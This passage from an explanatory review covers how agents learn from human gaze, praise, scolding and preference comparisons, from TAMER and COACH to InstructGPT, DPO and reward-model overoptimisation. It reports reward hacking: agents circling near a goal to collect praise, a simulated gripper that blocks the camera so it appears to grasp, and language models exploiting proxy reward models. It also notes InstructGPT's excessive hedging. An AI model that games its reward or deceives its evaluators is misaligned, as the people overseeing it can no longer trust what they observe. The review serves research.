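Vision-language models may have learned something about human attention without any gaze training. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested two models, Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-4-26B, on nearly 5,000 photos of everyday scenes. The models had to list the places they would examine if they were searching for a certain object or trying to remember the scene. For each goal, ten people had looked at each photo while an eye tracker recorded their gaze.

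When the object was in the photo, Qwen's answers for the search task had an average correlation of 0.73 with the gaze of people who were searching, and only 0.15 with the gaze of people who were memorising the scene. A model can get a high correlation with searchers just by finding the object. But when the object was missing, the correlation was still 0.45 with searchers, compared with 0.19 with memorisers. To predict where people look for a bottle that isn't there, a model needs information about where bottles usually are. Gemma's results were similar. Neither model predicted the order in which people searched much better than chance.

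This raises the question of whether robots need human gaze, but π0.5 was also built from a vision-language model and still improved with gaze training. It may encode less information about human attention than the larger models Zhang tested, or it may not use that information when it chooses movements. Zhang found that the attention weights inside Qwen and Gemma matched human gaze less well than the models' answers did, so training the weights directly could still help. The answers could also serve as an easy source of predicted gaze, which researchers could compare with eye-tracker recordings.

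Attention weights are also imperfect evidence of what a policy relies on. A weight shows how strongly one layer draws on a patch, but the same information may influence the robot's movements through other patches and layers. *GazeAct* includes pictures of the gaze-trained model's attention concentrated on the rice cooker's button. Because the researchers had trained these weights to match human gaze, the pictures mainly confirm that the training worked.

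Saran and colleagues recognised this problem and used a second test, in which they blurred one small area of a game image at a time and measured how much the network's output changed. In an example from Breakout, blurring the ball affected the network trained with gaze but not the one trained without it. In an example from Ms. Pac-Man, the network's output did not depend on one of the two places the person was attending to, and gaze had not improved the score in that game. The robot trials are stronger evidence that gaze helps, because comparing success rates doesn't require interpreting attention weights.

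### Costs and missing replications

The evidence comes from few research groups. Pani and Yang worked on both studies of gaze penalties for vision-language-action models. The main Atari studies share an author, Ruohan Zhang. Saran and colleagues used the Atari-HEAD recordings for training. An independent group would need to repeat the comparison between recorded gaze, predicted gaze and no gaze on its own robots.

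Recording gaze also makes teleoperation more complicated. The GazeAct operators had to work from a screen that showed one camera at a time, and the researchers calibrated the eye tracker for each person and again on each new day. The 6-point advantage of recorded over predicted gaze may not justify the extra work if the same effort could produce more demonstrations.

Gaze is also personal data. A recording can reveal what catches a person's attention or how tired they are, even if they only agreed to show a robot how to load a tray. The researchers keep the original gaze recordings so they can later improve the transfer between cameras, but these recordings contain more information about the operators than the patch shares used in training. The glasses used in Gaze2Act film whatever is in front of the user, which in a home may include other people.

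### Why this is not yet joint attention

A robot trained with GazeAct has learned to attend to the kinds of places where operators looked during training. It doesn't follow anyone's gaze when it works, so if its owner stared at a cup about to fall off the table, the robot would not respond to her gaze.

Gaze2Act comes closer to joint attention, because the user deliberately directs the robot's attention to an object. But joint attention also requires each party to be aware of what the other is attending to. The robot receives an outline around a cup and has no representation of the person looking at the cup. It also can't look back at the user to check that it has understood, or direct her attention to something she has missed, such as a second cup hidden behind the first.

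## Rewarding and scolding an agent while it learns

Treating a person's praise and scolding as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning can go badly wrong, because most people praise generously and change their standards as the agent improves. The algorithms researchers have developed since the 2000s differ mainly in how they interpret praise.

### Sophie's Kitchen

In 2006, 18 people tried to teach a simulated cook called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The program behind Sophie was a standard reinforcement learner. The participants could drag the mouse up or down at any moment to send it a reward between −1 and 1, but they couldn't tell it what to do.

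They could also click on an object to show that a reward was about that object. The algorithm ignored these clicks and applied every reward to Sophie's latest action and its result. Thomaz and colleagues recorded the clicks to find out what people were trying to communicate.

Although the instructions described the rewards as feedback, many participants used them to give directions. While Sophie was facing the shelf, 15 of the 18 praised an empty bowl or tray that was still on it. They apparently meant "use this next", but the algorithm could only treat the praise as approval of Sophie's last action. Eight participants gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the last object Sophie had used.

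On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive. Even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still making many mistakes, most people praised more than they scolded. Some said they thought the agent would learn better from praise. Others may have stopped scolding because Sophie didn't visibly react to it.

Thomaz and colleagues had expected people to give less feedback as they got used to the task, but people gave more over the first three quarters of training. Many became more active once they noticed that their feedback was working. The extra rewards would have helped a reinforcement learner more if they had come at the start.

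All but one of the participants taught Sophie the task, but much of what they tried to communicate did not reach the agent. In *Teachable robots*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2008) therefore changed the agent to suit its teachers. People could now direct Sophie's attention to an object, and the agent would choose an action that involved it. With this guidance, Sophie needed roughly half as many attempts to learn the task. The researchers also added an "undo" response to scolding. If a person scolded Sophie for picking up the wrong object, for example, it put the object down, so the person could see that the scolding had worked.

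### Learning to predict the trainer

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, proposed a method called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A TAMER agent doesn't try to collect as much praise as possible over time. It learns to predict how the trainer would judge each action, then takes the one with the best prediction:

1. The trainer watches the agent and presses one key for "good" (+1) or another for "bad" (−1).
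2. The computer estimates which recent actions the key press refers to.
3. It adjusts a model Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the trainer's judgement of action a in state s.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest Ĥ in its current state.

If the trainer doesn't press a key, the model stays the same, because she may be looking away or may have stopped training. The agent doesn't need to try random actions. If she keeps scolding an action, the model's prediction for it eventually falls below its prediction for another action, and the agent tries that one instead.

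The agent can ignore the long-term consequences of its actions because the trainer has already considered them. If she praises a move in Tetris because it leaves room for the next piece, the later benefit is part of her judgement. This turns the problem into supervised learning, which is usually easier than reinforcement learning.

Nine people used TAMER to train agents to play Tetris. By the third game, the agents cleared an average of 66 lines. A comparable method that learned without a trainer took about 120 games to reach 50 lines per game. Other programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but only after thousands of games. TAMER learned much faster at first but stopped improving much earlier. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent any further.

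### Assigning credit for one button press

In the game Mountain Car, a car in a valley has to drive back and forth to gain enough momentum to climb a hill. The car takes a new action about every 150 milliseconds, so a trainer can't judge each action separately. Knox and Stone assumed that she presses a key 0.2 to 0.6 seconds after the action she is judging, and that all delays in this range are equally likely. Each action receives credit equal to the probability that she was judging it.

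Suppose she presses "good" just as a new action begins. The credit for the four actions before it is:

| When the action took place | Time within the 0.4-second window | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 seconds ago | 0 | 0% |
| 0.15 to 0.30 seconds ago | 0.10 seconds | 25% |
| 0.30 to 0.45 seconds ago | 0.15 seconds | 37.5% |
| 0.45 to 0.60 seconds ago | 0.15 seconds | 37.5% |

If the model's predictions for the last three rows were 0.2, 0.4 and 0, the prediction for the key press as a whole is

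0.25 × 0.2 + 0.375 × 0.4 + 0.375 × 0 = 0.2

The key press was worth 1, so the error is 0.8. The computer changes each prediction by the error times the credit times a step size. If the step size is 0.1 and the model treats the three actions as unrelated, the new predictions are 0.22, 0.43 and 0.03.

At least two of these three actions get credit they didn't earn. This matters little if the unearned ones vary from one key press to the next, because only the action the trainer means will get credit consistently. But if the car always does something useless just before the right move, the useless action will consistently get credit too.

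Nineteen people trained agents for Mountain Car. For the first five attempts, their agents did better on average than a standard reinforcement learner tuned to do well over 20 attempts. After that, the two were about equal. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the others.

### Walking in circles for praise

A TAMER agent gives no weight to future praise, equivalent to a discount factor γ of 0. Reinforcement learners usually use a value close to 1. Knox and Stone showed in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* why a value close to 1 is risky when a person gives the rewards.

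Suppose an agent is one step away from a goal that ends the task. The trainer gives 1 point for every step towards the goal and doesn't react to steps away from it. If the agent enters the goal, it earns 1 point and then nothing more. If it keeps stepping back and forward again, it earns

γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ / (1 − γ²)

With γ = 0.99, this comes to about 50 points, so the agent will pace up and down in front of the goal. Raising the reward for the goal to 10 points wouldn't change that behavior. With γ = 0, only the reward for the next step counts, and the agent enters the goal.

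Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. It arises easily because people give so much praise. In two earlier experiments with TAMER, 45 of 46 trainers gave more praise than scolding, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines per game gave more praise than scolding.

Knox and Stone tested how much the discount factor matters by using predictions from the models of the 19 Mountain Car trainers as rewards for a reinforcement learner. With γ = 1, the car got the worst possible score with all 19 models, but it collected more predicted praise than with γ = 0.

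The 19 people had trained TAMER agents, and they might have given different feedback to a car that drove in circles. So in another experiment, 42 people trained agents live, each with one of five discount factors (γ). The agent had to cross a small maze, and the shortest route took 19 steps. The higher the discount factor, the fewer people got their agent to the goal all five times. The difference from γ = 0 was statistically significant for γ = 0.9 and γ = 1, but not for γ = 0.7.

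Some trainers adapted by scolding more, and one reported that the robot responded only to punishment. But under the feedback from 35 of the 42 trainers, at least one loop still earned more praise than scolding. An agent with γ = 1 could accumulate unlimited reward by repeating that loop forever.

Because a TAMER agent ignores the future, it learns which actions the trainer likes but not what the goal is. If somebody puts a chair in its usual path, the trainer may have to teach it a new route, whereas an agent that had learned the goal could plan one.

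In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox and Stone also studied tasks that continue indefinitely. Suppose the agent in the example above returns to a starting point 19 steps away each time it reaches the goal. It now earns 1 point per step by walking to the goal repeatedly, but only half a point per step by pacing, so it has no reason to avoid the goal. But an agent that plans ahead like this also needs a model of how its actions change the world.

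### Bowling better than the trainer

The original TAMER agents used simple linear models, which work poorly when the input is a raw image. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced them with a neural network and tested it on the Atari game Bowling, where the player chooses where to release the ball and can make it spin once on its way to the pins.

A network trained in advance on game images compressed the two latest images from 51,200 pixel values to 100 numbers. During training with a person, only a much smaller network had to learn to predict the trainer's judgement from these numbers. People gave feedback only about once every 25 time steps, so the computer stored every judgement and trained on it repeatedly.

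Nine people each played two games, practised giving feedback for 10 minutes, and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes. After training, all nine agents played at least as well as their trainers, and six played better. The agents' average score passed the trainers' average after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's after 15. The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the same images in 15 minutes.

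In the video game Bowling, a trainer only has to recognise a good result, which means counting the fallen pins. Reinforcement learners of the time did badly at the game even after days of training, probably because its score gives them little information. DeepMind's Agent57 exceeded the standard human score in 2020 without a trainer, but it needed far more practice than a person could supervise.

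The experiment also showed that the right delay to assume between an action and its feedback depends on when the result becomes visible, as well as how fast the trainer reacts. Trainers usually waited to see how many pins fell, so their judgement came 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. Warnell and colleagues therefore spread the credit over about 4 seconds. The agents did worse when they used a distribution from the original TAMER paper that favoured more recent actions.

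### Praise for doing better than before

Many parents praise a toddler for eating soup with only a few spills, but not a ten-year-old. Knox and Stone suspected that people treat agents similarly, and MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this with a virtual dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017).

The dog had to walk to a yellow square as quickly as possible without stepping on green ones. Online participants learned that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. Bad dogs walked straight across the green squares, alright dogs took a detour around them, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route. After each step, participants gave feedback on a scale from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise).

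The dog showed its usual behaviour in the first two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the detour. These are the ratings for its first step in that round:

| Earlier behaviour | Median rating | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 24 | 9.8 |
| Alright | −23.5 | −18.3 |
| Good | −18 | −10.8 |

People tended to praise the step if the dog had previously been bad and to punish it otherwise. An algorithm that assumes a fixed judgement for each action would treat these ratings as contradictory.

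MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles an advantage, which measures how much better an action is than what the agent would normally do:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q is the expected return after taking action a in state s, and V is the expected return from s under the agent's current policy. If crossing the green squares is worth 2 points, the detour 6 and the shortest route 10, the detour's advantage is 4 for a bad dog, 0 for an alright dog and −4 for a good dog.

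The experiment only partly supports this. If ratings followed the advantage, the alright dog would have received neutral ratings and the good dog the harshest, but the alright dog's ratings were at least as harsh as the good dog's. Participants may have punished the alright dog for failing to improve. The study clearly shows that feedback depends on what the agent did before, but it doesn't show that people follow the formula for advantage.

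### COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea and called it COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). In many reinforcement learners, a network called the critic estimates the advantage of each action, and the policy changes accordingly. In COACH, the person's feedback f replaces the critic:

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

where θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, π(s, a) is the probability it gave to the action it took, and α is the step size. The gradient ∇π points in the direction in which changing θ increases this probability fastest. Positive feedback therefore makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. Dividing by π compensates for the fact that the agent takes likely actions more often and so gets feedback on them more often.

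Suppose the dog takes the detour 80% of the time and the shortest route 20%. The policy stores one number for each route and converts these numbers into probabilities with the exponential formula used for noisily rational choice. If the dog takes the shortest route and α = 0.1, feedback of 1 raises the probability of this route from 20% to about 23%, and feedback of 4 raises it to about 32%. Feedback of −1 lowers it to about 18%.

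If the trainer's feedback equals the advantage, COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. In theory, a general bias towards praise does no harm. If the trainer adds the same amount to her feedback for every action in a given state, the extra updates cancel out on average, because making one action more likely makes the others less likely. But this only works if she responds to every action, which real trainers often fail to do.

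For robots that make many decisions per second, COACH keeps a fading record of recent actions, called an eligibility trace, so that one piece of feedback can apply to several of them. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. Feedback applied first to the action taken about 0.2 seconds earlier. For ordinary feedback of +1 or −1, the credit shrank by 5% with each earlier action, so an action one second further back got about a fifth of the full credit. For special praise of +4, the credit shrank so slowly that an action a minute further back still got over 80%.

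One of the researchers used COACH to teach the robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. To teach it to drive to a cylinder, the researcher first trained it to follow a pink ball. The researcher then used the ball as a lure, as animal trainers do, to lead the robot to the cylinder, and gave the special praise for the whole sequence.

TAMER learned three of the behaviours but failed at the two that the researcher taught in stages, including the one with the lure. It also tended to forget what it had learned earlier. For example, the researcher first used a rapid series of praises to teach the robot to stay by the ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed, but it drove off after the researcher praised it once. TAMER treats each piece of feedback as the correct value for the action, so a single praise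 lowered its high estimate for staying. With COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely.

This comparison favours COACH somewhat, because its developer did the training and used strategies that suit it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes Deep COACH, which extends the method to raw images in Minecraft. But COACH can go wrong if people give a different kind of feedback than it expects. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues found that COACH can learn a suboptimal policy from three plausible kinds of feedback, including feedback based on the advantage. They proved that a modified version, E-COACH, converges with all three.

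### Praise as evidence

In 2013, Shane Griffith and colleagues, including Thomaz, proposed treating feedback as evidence about which action is right. They called this policy shaping. If each judgement is correct with probability C, the probability that an action is right is

P(right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

where Δ is the number of times the person has approved of the action in that state minus the number of times she has disapproved. With C = 0.8, one approval gives 80% and two give 94%. One approval and one disapproval cancel out and give 50%.

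The agent can combine the person's feedback with what it has learned from trial and error by multiplying the probabilities. Suppose its own experience favours right over left by 70% to 30%, while the person's feedback favours left by 80% to 20%. The products are 0.24 for left and 0.14 for right, so the agent goes left 63% of the time. More experience of its own can eventually outweigh a few mistaken judgements by the person.

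The agent never adds up praise, so it has no reason to walk in circles to earn more. But as MacGlashan and colleagues point out, policy shaping also assumes that people's standards stay the same. If a trainer praises the dog's detour at first and scolds it later, the two judgements cancel out in the formula, even though the later one reflects what the trainer wants now.

### Praise as communication

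Mark Ho, Fiery Cushman, Michael Littman and Joseph Austerweil studied how people expect a learner to respond to praise. A teacher might expect the learner to seek as much reward as possible. She would then have to make sure that no wrong behaviour brings more reward than punishment overall. Or she might use praise and punishment to communicate which actions are right, and rely on the learner to understand that she is teaching.

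In a 2015 study, people trained a virtual animal in a task where feedback meant to communicate would differ from feedback meant as rewards for the learner to maximise. People judged isolated actions in one experiment and taught a learner over time in the other. In both, their feedback fitted communication better than reward-setting. A longer 2019 paper reported three sets of experiments and again found that people were strongly biased towards communicating.

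Positive circuits, loops of actions that earn more praise than scolding, are common because trainers use praise to tell the learner that a step towards the goal was right. They don't expect the learner to go back and repeat the step for more praise. An algorithm should therefore estimate what the trainer would be likely to say if each action were right or wrong, instead of simply adding up the praise.

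A trainer's silence can also be informative. Suppose a trainer praises 80% of right actions, scolds 20% of wrong ones, and otherwise stays silent. If right and wrong actions are equally common, an action met with silence has an 80% chance of being wrong. If a trainer scolds often and rarely praises, silence would suggest approval. An algorithm called SABL, by Robert Loftin and colleagues, can learn how often a particular trainer praises and punishes, whereas TAMER ignores silence.

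### Fifty trainers with changing standards

In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) used recordings of 50 people who had each trained agents in three video games by continuously rating the agents from −1 to 1. Training lasted 5 minutes for a bowling game and 10 minutes each for a treasure hunt and a game of hide and seek. An earlier system, GUIDE, trained a network to predict these ratings so that the agent could keep learning after the person had left.

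Ji and Chen found that the same person often gave very different ratings to nearly identical behaviour at different times. They attribute this mainly to rising expectations. Early in a treasure hunt, people may praise an agent just for exploring, but later they expect it to find the treasure. Lapses in attention could also produce inconsistent ratings.

If a trainer's standards change during training, a network that learns from her ratings can rank behaviors in the wrong order. Suppose she rates exploring 0.6 and standing still 0.1 at the start, but −0.2 and −0.7 later. She always rates exploring higher. But if the agent mostly stands still early and mostly explores late, standing still will get the higher average rating.

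Pref-GUIDE compares only ratings from the same five seconds. Ten consecutive ratings yield 45 pairs, and in each pair the behaviour with the higher rating counts as preferred. If the ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale, the pair counts as a tie. A reward model then learns from these pairs, as it would if the person had compared recordings directly.

With feedback from the 15 people who scored best on cognitive tests, this method beat GUIDE in all three games. With feedback from all 50 people, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure hunt. Ji and Chen then trained a separate reward model for each person, had all 50 models vote on each pair, and used the share of votes for each behaviour as the new training target. Agents trained this way did best in every game. In the treasure hunt and hide and seek, they also beat agents trained with a reward that experts designed.

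Voting takes far more human work, since 50 people training for 10 minutes each is more than eight hours. But the extra data doesn't fully explain the improvement. When Ji and Chen trained a single reward model on everyone's data, it did better than voting in bowling but worse in the two harder games, where people's judgements probably conflicted more.

Because a rating doesn't show the agent what to do instead, *CueLearner* (2025) uses relative feedback, in which the person indicates how the agent could improve an action, such as by turning further left. The person chooses from a few simple options and doesn't need to know the best action. A separate policy learns to imitate this advice, so the agent can apply it in situations where the person gave none. Like the clicks on the bowl in Sophie's Kitchen, these cues let people direct the agent's next action as well as judge its last one.

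## Learning from comparisons, from a simulated backflip to language models

Pref-GUIDE turned ratings that people had already given into comparisons, but researchers can also ask for comparisons from the start. A simulated robot learned to do backflips this way in 2017, and in 2022 OpenAI used the same method to train language models to follow instructions. In both cases a reward model learned to predict people's choices and then supplied the reward. The method's main weakness is that an agent can find behaviour that the reward model scores highly but people would not like.

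### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught backflips to Hopper, a simulated robot with one leg. Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The robot practises, and a reinforcement learner adjusts its policy to earn as much predicted reward as possible.
2. The computer takes pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the robot's attempts. A person picks the better clip, marks the two as equally good, or says that she can't compare them.
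3. The reward model trains on all the answers so far, leaving out the pairs the person couldn't compare. Its updated predictions become the robot's new reward.

After 900 comparisons, Hopper could do a backflip, land upright and repeat it. The comparisons took less than an hour of human time, while the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, but the robot trained with that reward flipped much less elegantly. The researchers made the backflip comparisons themselves, so this doesn't show how well an outsider would have done.

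For most of the standard tasks, contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm made the comparisons after reading a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons per task did almost as well as agents that received the true reward.

The results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In the racing game Enduro, the agent beat a comparable reinforcement learner that had access to the score. That learner rarely overtook another car by chance, whereas people preferred clips in which the agent was at least getting closer to one. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. Each result with human feedback comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. *Reward learning from human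 preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) later combined such comparisons with demonstrations.

People have to keep comparing clips as the agent improves. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the agent in Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up the same rally forever. The reward model had learned only from early, clumsy play, so its predictions were unreliable for anything the agent learned to do later.

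Even continuous feedback can't correct a mistake that people don't notice. One simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to put its gripper between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping on the video. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier to judge depth.

### From one choice to a better reward model

The reward model predicts a reward for each moment of a clip. Let R_A and R_B be the sums of these predictions for clips A and B. If the person's choice is noisily rational with β = 1, she picks A with probability

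P(A) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(R_A) gives

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B))) = σ(R_A − R_B)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model, after a paper that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely each is to win.

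Training looks for the reward model that makes the recorded choices most probable. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is the product of the individual ones. Maximising this product is the same as minimising

L = −Σ log σ(R_chosen − R_rejected)

A tie counts as half a choice for each clip.

Suppose clip A shows Hopper tipping backwards and clip B shows it standing still. The reward model gives A a total of 1.0 and B a total of 1.5, so it predicts a 38% chance that the person will pick A. She picks A, so the loss is −log 0.38, or 0.97. The loss falls at a rate of 1 − 0.38 = 0.62 per unit increase in A's total or decrease in B's. If we treat the two totals as independent and use a step size of 0.5, A's total rises to 1.31 and B's falls to 1.19. The model now gives A a 53% chance, and the loss is 0.63. If the model had already given A a 95% chance, each total would have moved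 by only 0.025.

The computer adjusts the network's weights, so the predictions for similar clips change as well. This is how the reward model can score 70 hours of practice after less than an hour of feedback.

Christiano and colleagues changed the formula because people sometimes press the wrong button even when the choice is obvious. They assumed that 10% of answers are random, which makes the probability of choosing A 0.9 × P(A) + 0.05. If A is 10 points better than B and the person accidentally picks B, the loss is about 3 with this change and 10 without it, so a single mistake has less influence on the reward model.

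### InstructGPT

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had learned to predict the next word in text from the internet, and it often continued a request instead of fulfilling it. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it wrote a list of other story assignments. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three stages, with the help of about 40 contractors:

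1. Contractors write good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 trains to predict these answers word by word. This is supervised fine-tuning, or behavioural cloning with words as the actions. The data included about 13,000 prompts.
2. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranks between four and nine answers written by the model. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons. A reward model trains on these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, using whole answers in place of clips.
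3. The language model answers about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The first stage gets the model to attempt the task, so that its answers are worth comparing. The second stage produces a way to reward answers that nobody has read. In the third stage, the model learns from its own answers, including its mistakes, whereas in the first it saw only good answers written by people.

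The reward in the third stage also includes a penalty for moving away from the model that came out of the first:

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and r is the reward model's score. The current model gives the answer probability π, and the model from the first stage, called the reference model, gives it probability π_ref. β sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the β for how reliably a person chooses. If β = 0.1 and an answer is 20 times as likely under the current model as under the reference model, the penalty is 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3 points.

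The average of the logarithm over the model's own answers is the KL divergence between the two models. The penalty is there because the reward model was trained mostly on answers from models like the reference model and may misjudge very different answers.

Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons when both models had 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt also included examples of good answers. They preferred the finished InstructGPT 73% of the time to a version trained only with supervised fine-tuning, without the last two stages. They even preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the full-sized GPT-3.

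In tasks where the answer should only use information from the prompt, such as summarising, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. InstructGPT's supervised and reinforcement learning runs together took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had, so the model had learned more than the tastes of the people who trained it. But it got worse at some standard tests of reading and translation. Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of this loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training data into the third stage.

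InstructGPT also hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had told the contractors to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and the reward model probably learned that preference.

### Direct preference optimisation

The third stage of InstructGPT's training is complicated, because the language model has to keep writing new answers and the reward model has to score them. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train the language model on the comparisons directly. Their method, DPO, follows from the same objective, which is to maximise the average of

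r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

over the model's answers. To find the best model, define

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref × exp(r/β) over all possible answers to x, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

If we put this into the objective, π_ref cancels and the average becomes

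−β × KL(π, π*) + β log Z(x)

The second term is the same for every model, and the KL divergence is zero only if π equals π*. So π* is the best possible model for this reward.

For example, suppose the reference model writes answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, and B's reward is 1 point higher. With β = 1, the best model writes B 40% of the time. With β = 0.5, it writes B 65% of the time, because a weaker penalty gives the reward more weight.

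We can't calculate Z(x) in practice, because there are far too many possible answers. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both answers have the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels. This leaves a loss that contains no reward model:

L = −log σ(β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

where y_w is the answer the person preferred and y_l is the other one. Minimising this loss trains the language model itself.

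Suppose both answers are 100 words long. Training has made each word of the preferred answer 5% more likely than under the reference model, and each word of the other 5% less likely. The logarithms of the two answers' probability ratios are then 4.9 and −5.1, a difference of 10. With β = 0.1, the model implies a 73% chance that a person would choose the preferred answer, up from 50% before training.

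DPO removes the separate reward model, the reinforcement learning and the need to generate new answers during training. It keeps the human comparisons, the Bradley-Terry assumption about how people choose, and the reference model with its penalty β. Because DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons, it loses one advantage of the third stage, where the model is scored on its own latest answers.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. In one test, the models summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared the results with summaries written by people. It chose DPO's summaries over the human ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. When people compared DPO and PPO directly, they chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. In the same comparison, GPT-4 chose DPO's summary 54% of the time when told to consider conciseness and 47% when not, apparently because it favoured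 long summaries more than people did.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

Training against a reward model favours answers that people like, but also answers that the reward model overrates. Beyond some point, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which is called overoptimisation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists repetitive, overly long and stylistically exaggerated answers as typical signs.

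It would take a huge number of human judgements to measure this precisely. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of people. They treated its score, the "gold" score, as the true quality of an answer. The experiment had three steps:

1. The gold model labels 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one with the higher gold score.
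2. A second reward model, the proxy, trains on these labels. The researchers tried proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
3. The computer optimises a language model's answers for the proxy's score, and the researchers check what happens to the gold score.

They optimised the answers in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In both cases, they measured the distance from the original model as d, the square root of the KL divergence. These curves fitted the gain in gold score:

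best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is different from the earlier ones. A larger α makes quality rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it fall sooner. Real quality starts to fall where the slope is zero, which is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so we can work out an example. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve gives:

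| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, the answer with the highest proxy score out of 60,000 is hardly better than the one with the highest score out of four. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold score well when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

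Random errors in the proxy can't fully explain the decline. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality plus random noise, and that quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance. On average, half of any gain in the score is then real and half is luck, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls.

A decline requires errors that grow as the answers move away from the training data. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout the comparisons because they contain more information. The proxy then learns that longer is better, and optimisation produces answers so long that the extra length makes them worse. Gao and colleagues think errors of this kind cause most of the decline.

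Larger proxies and more comparisons raised gold scores and reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies predicted the gold model's choices hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

DPO is also prone to overoptimisation, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

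### Remedies

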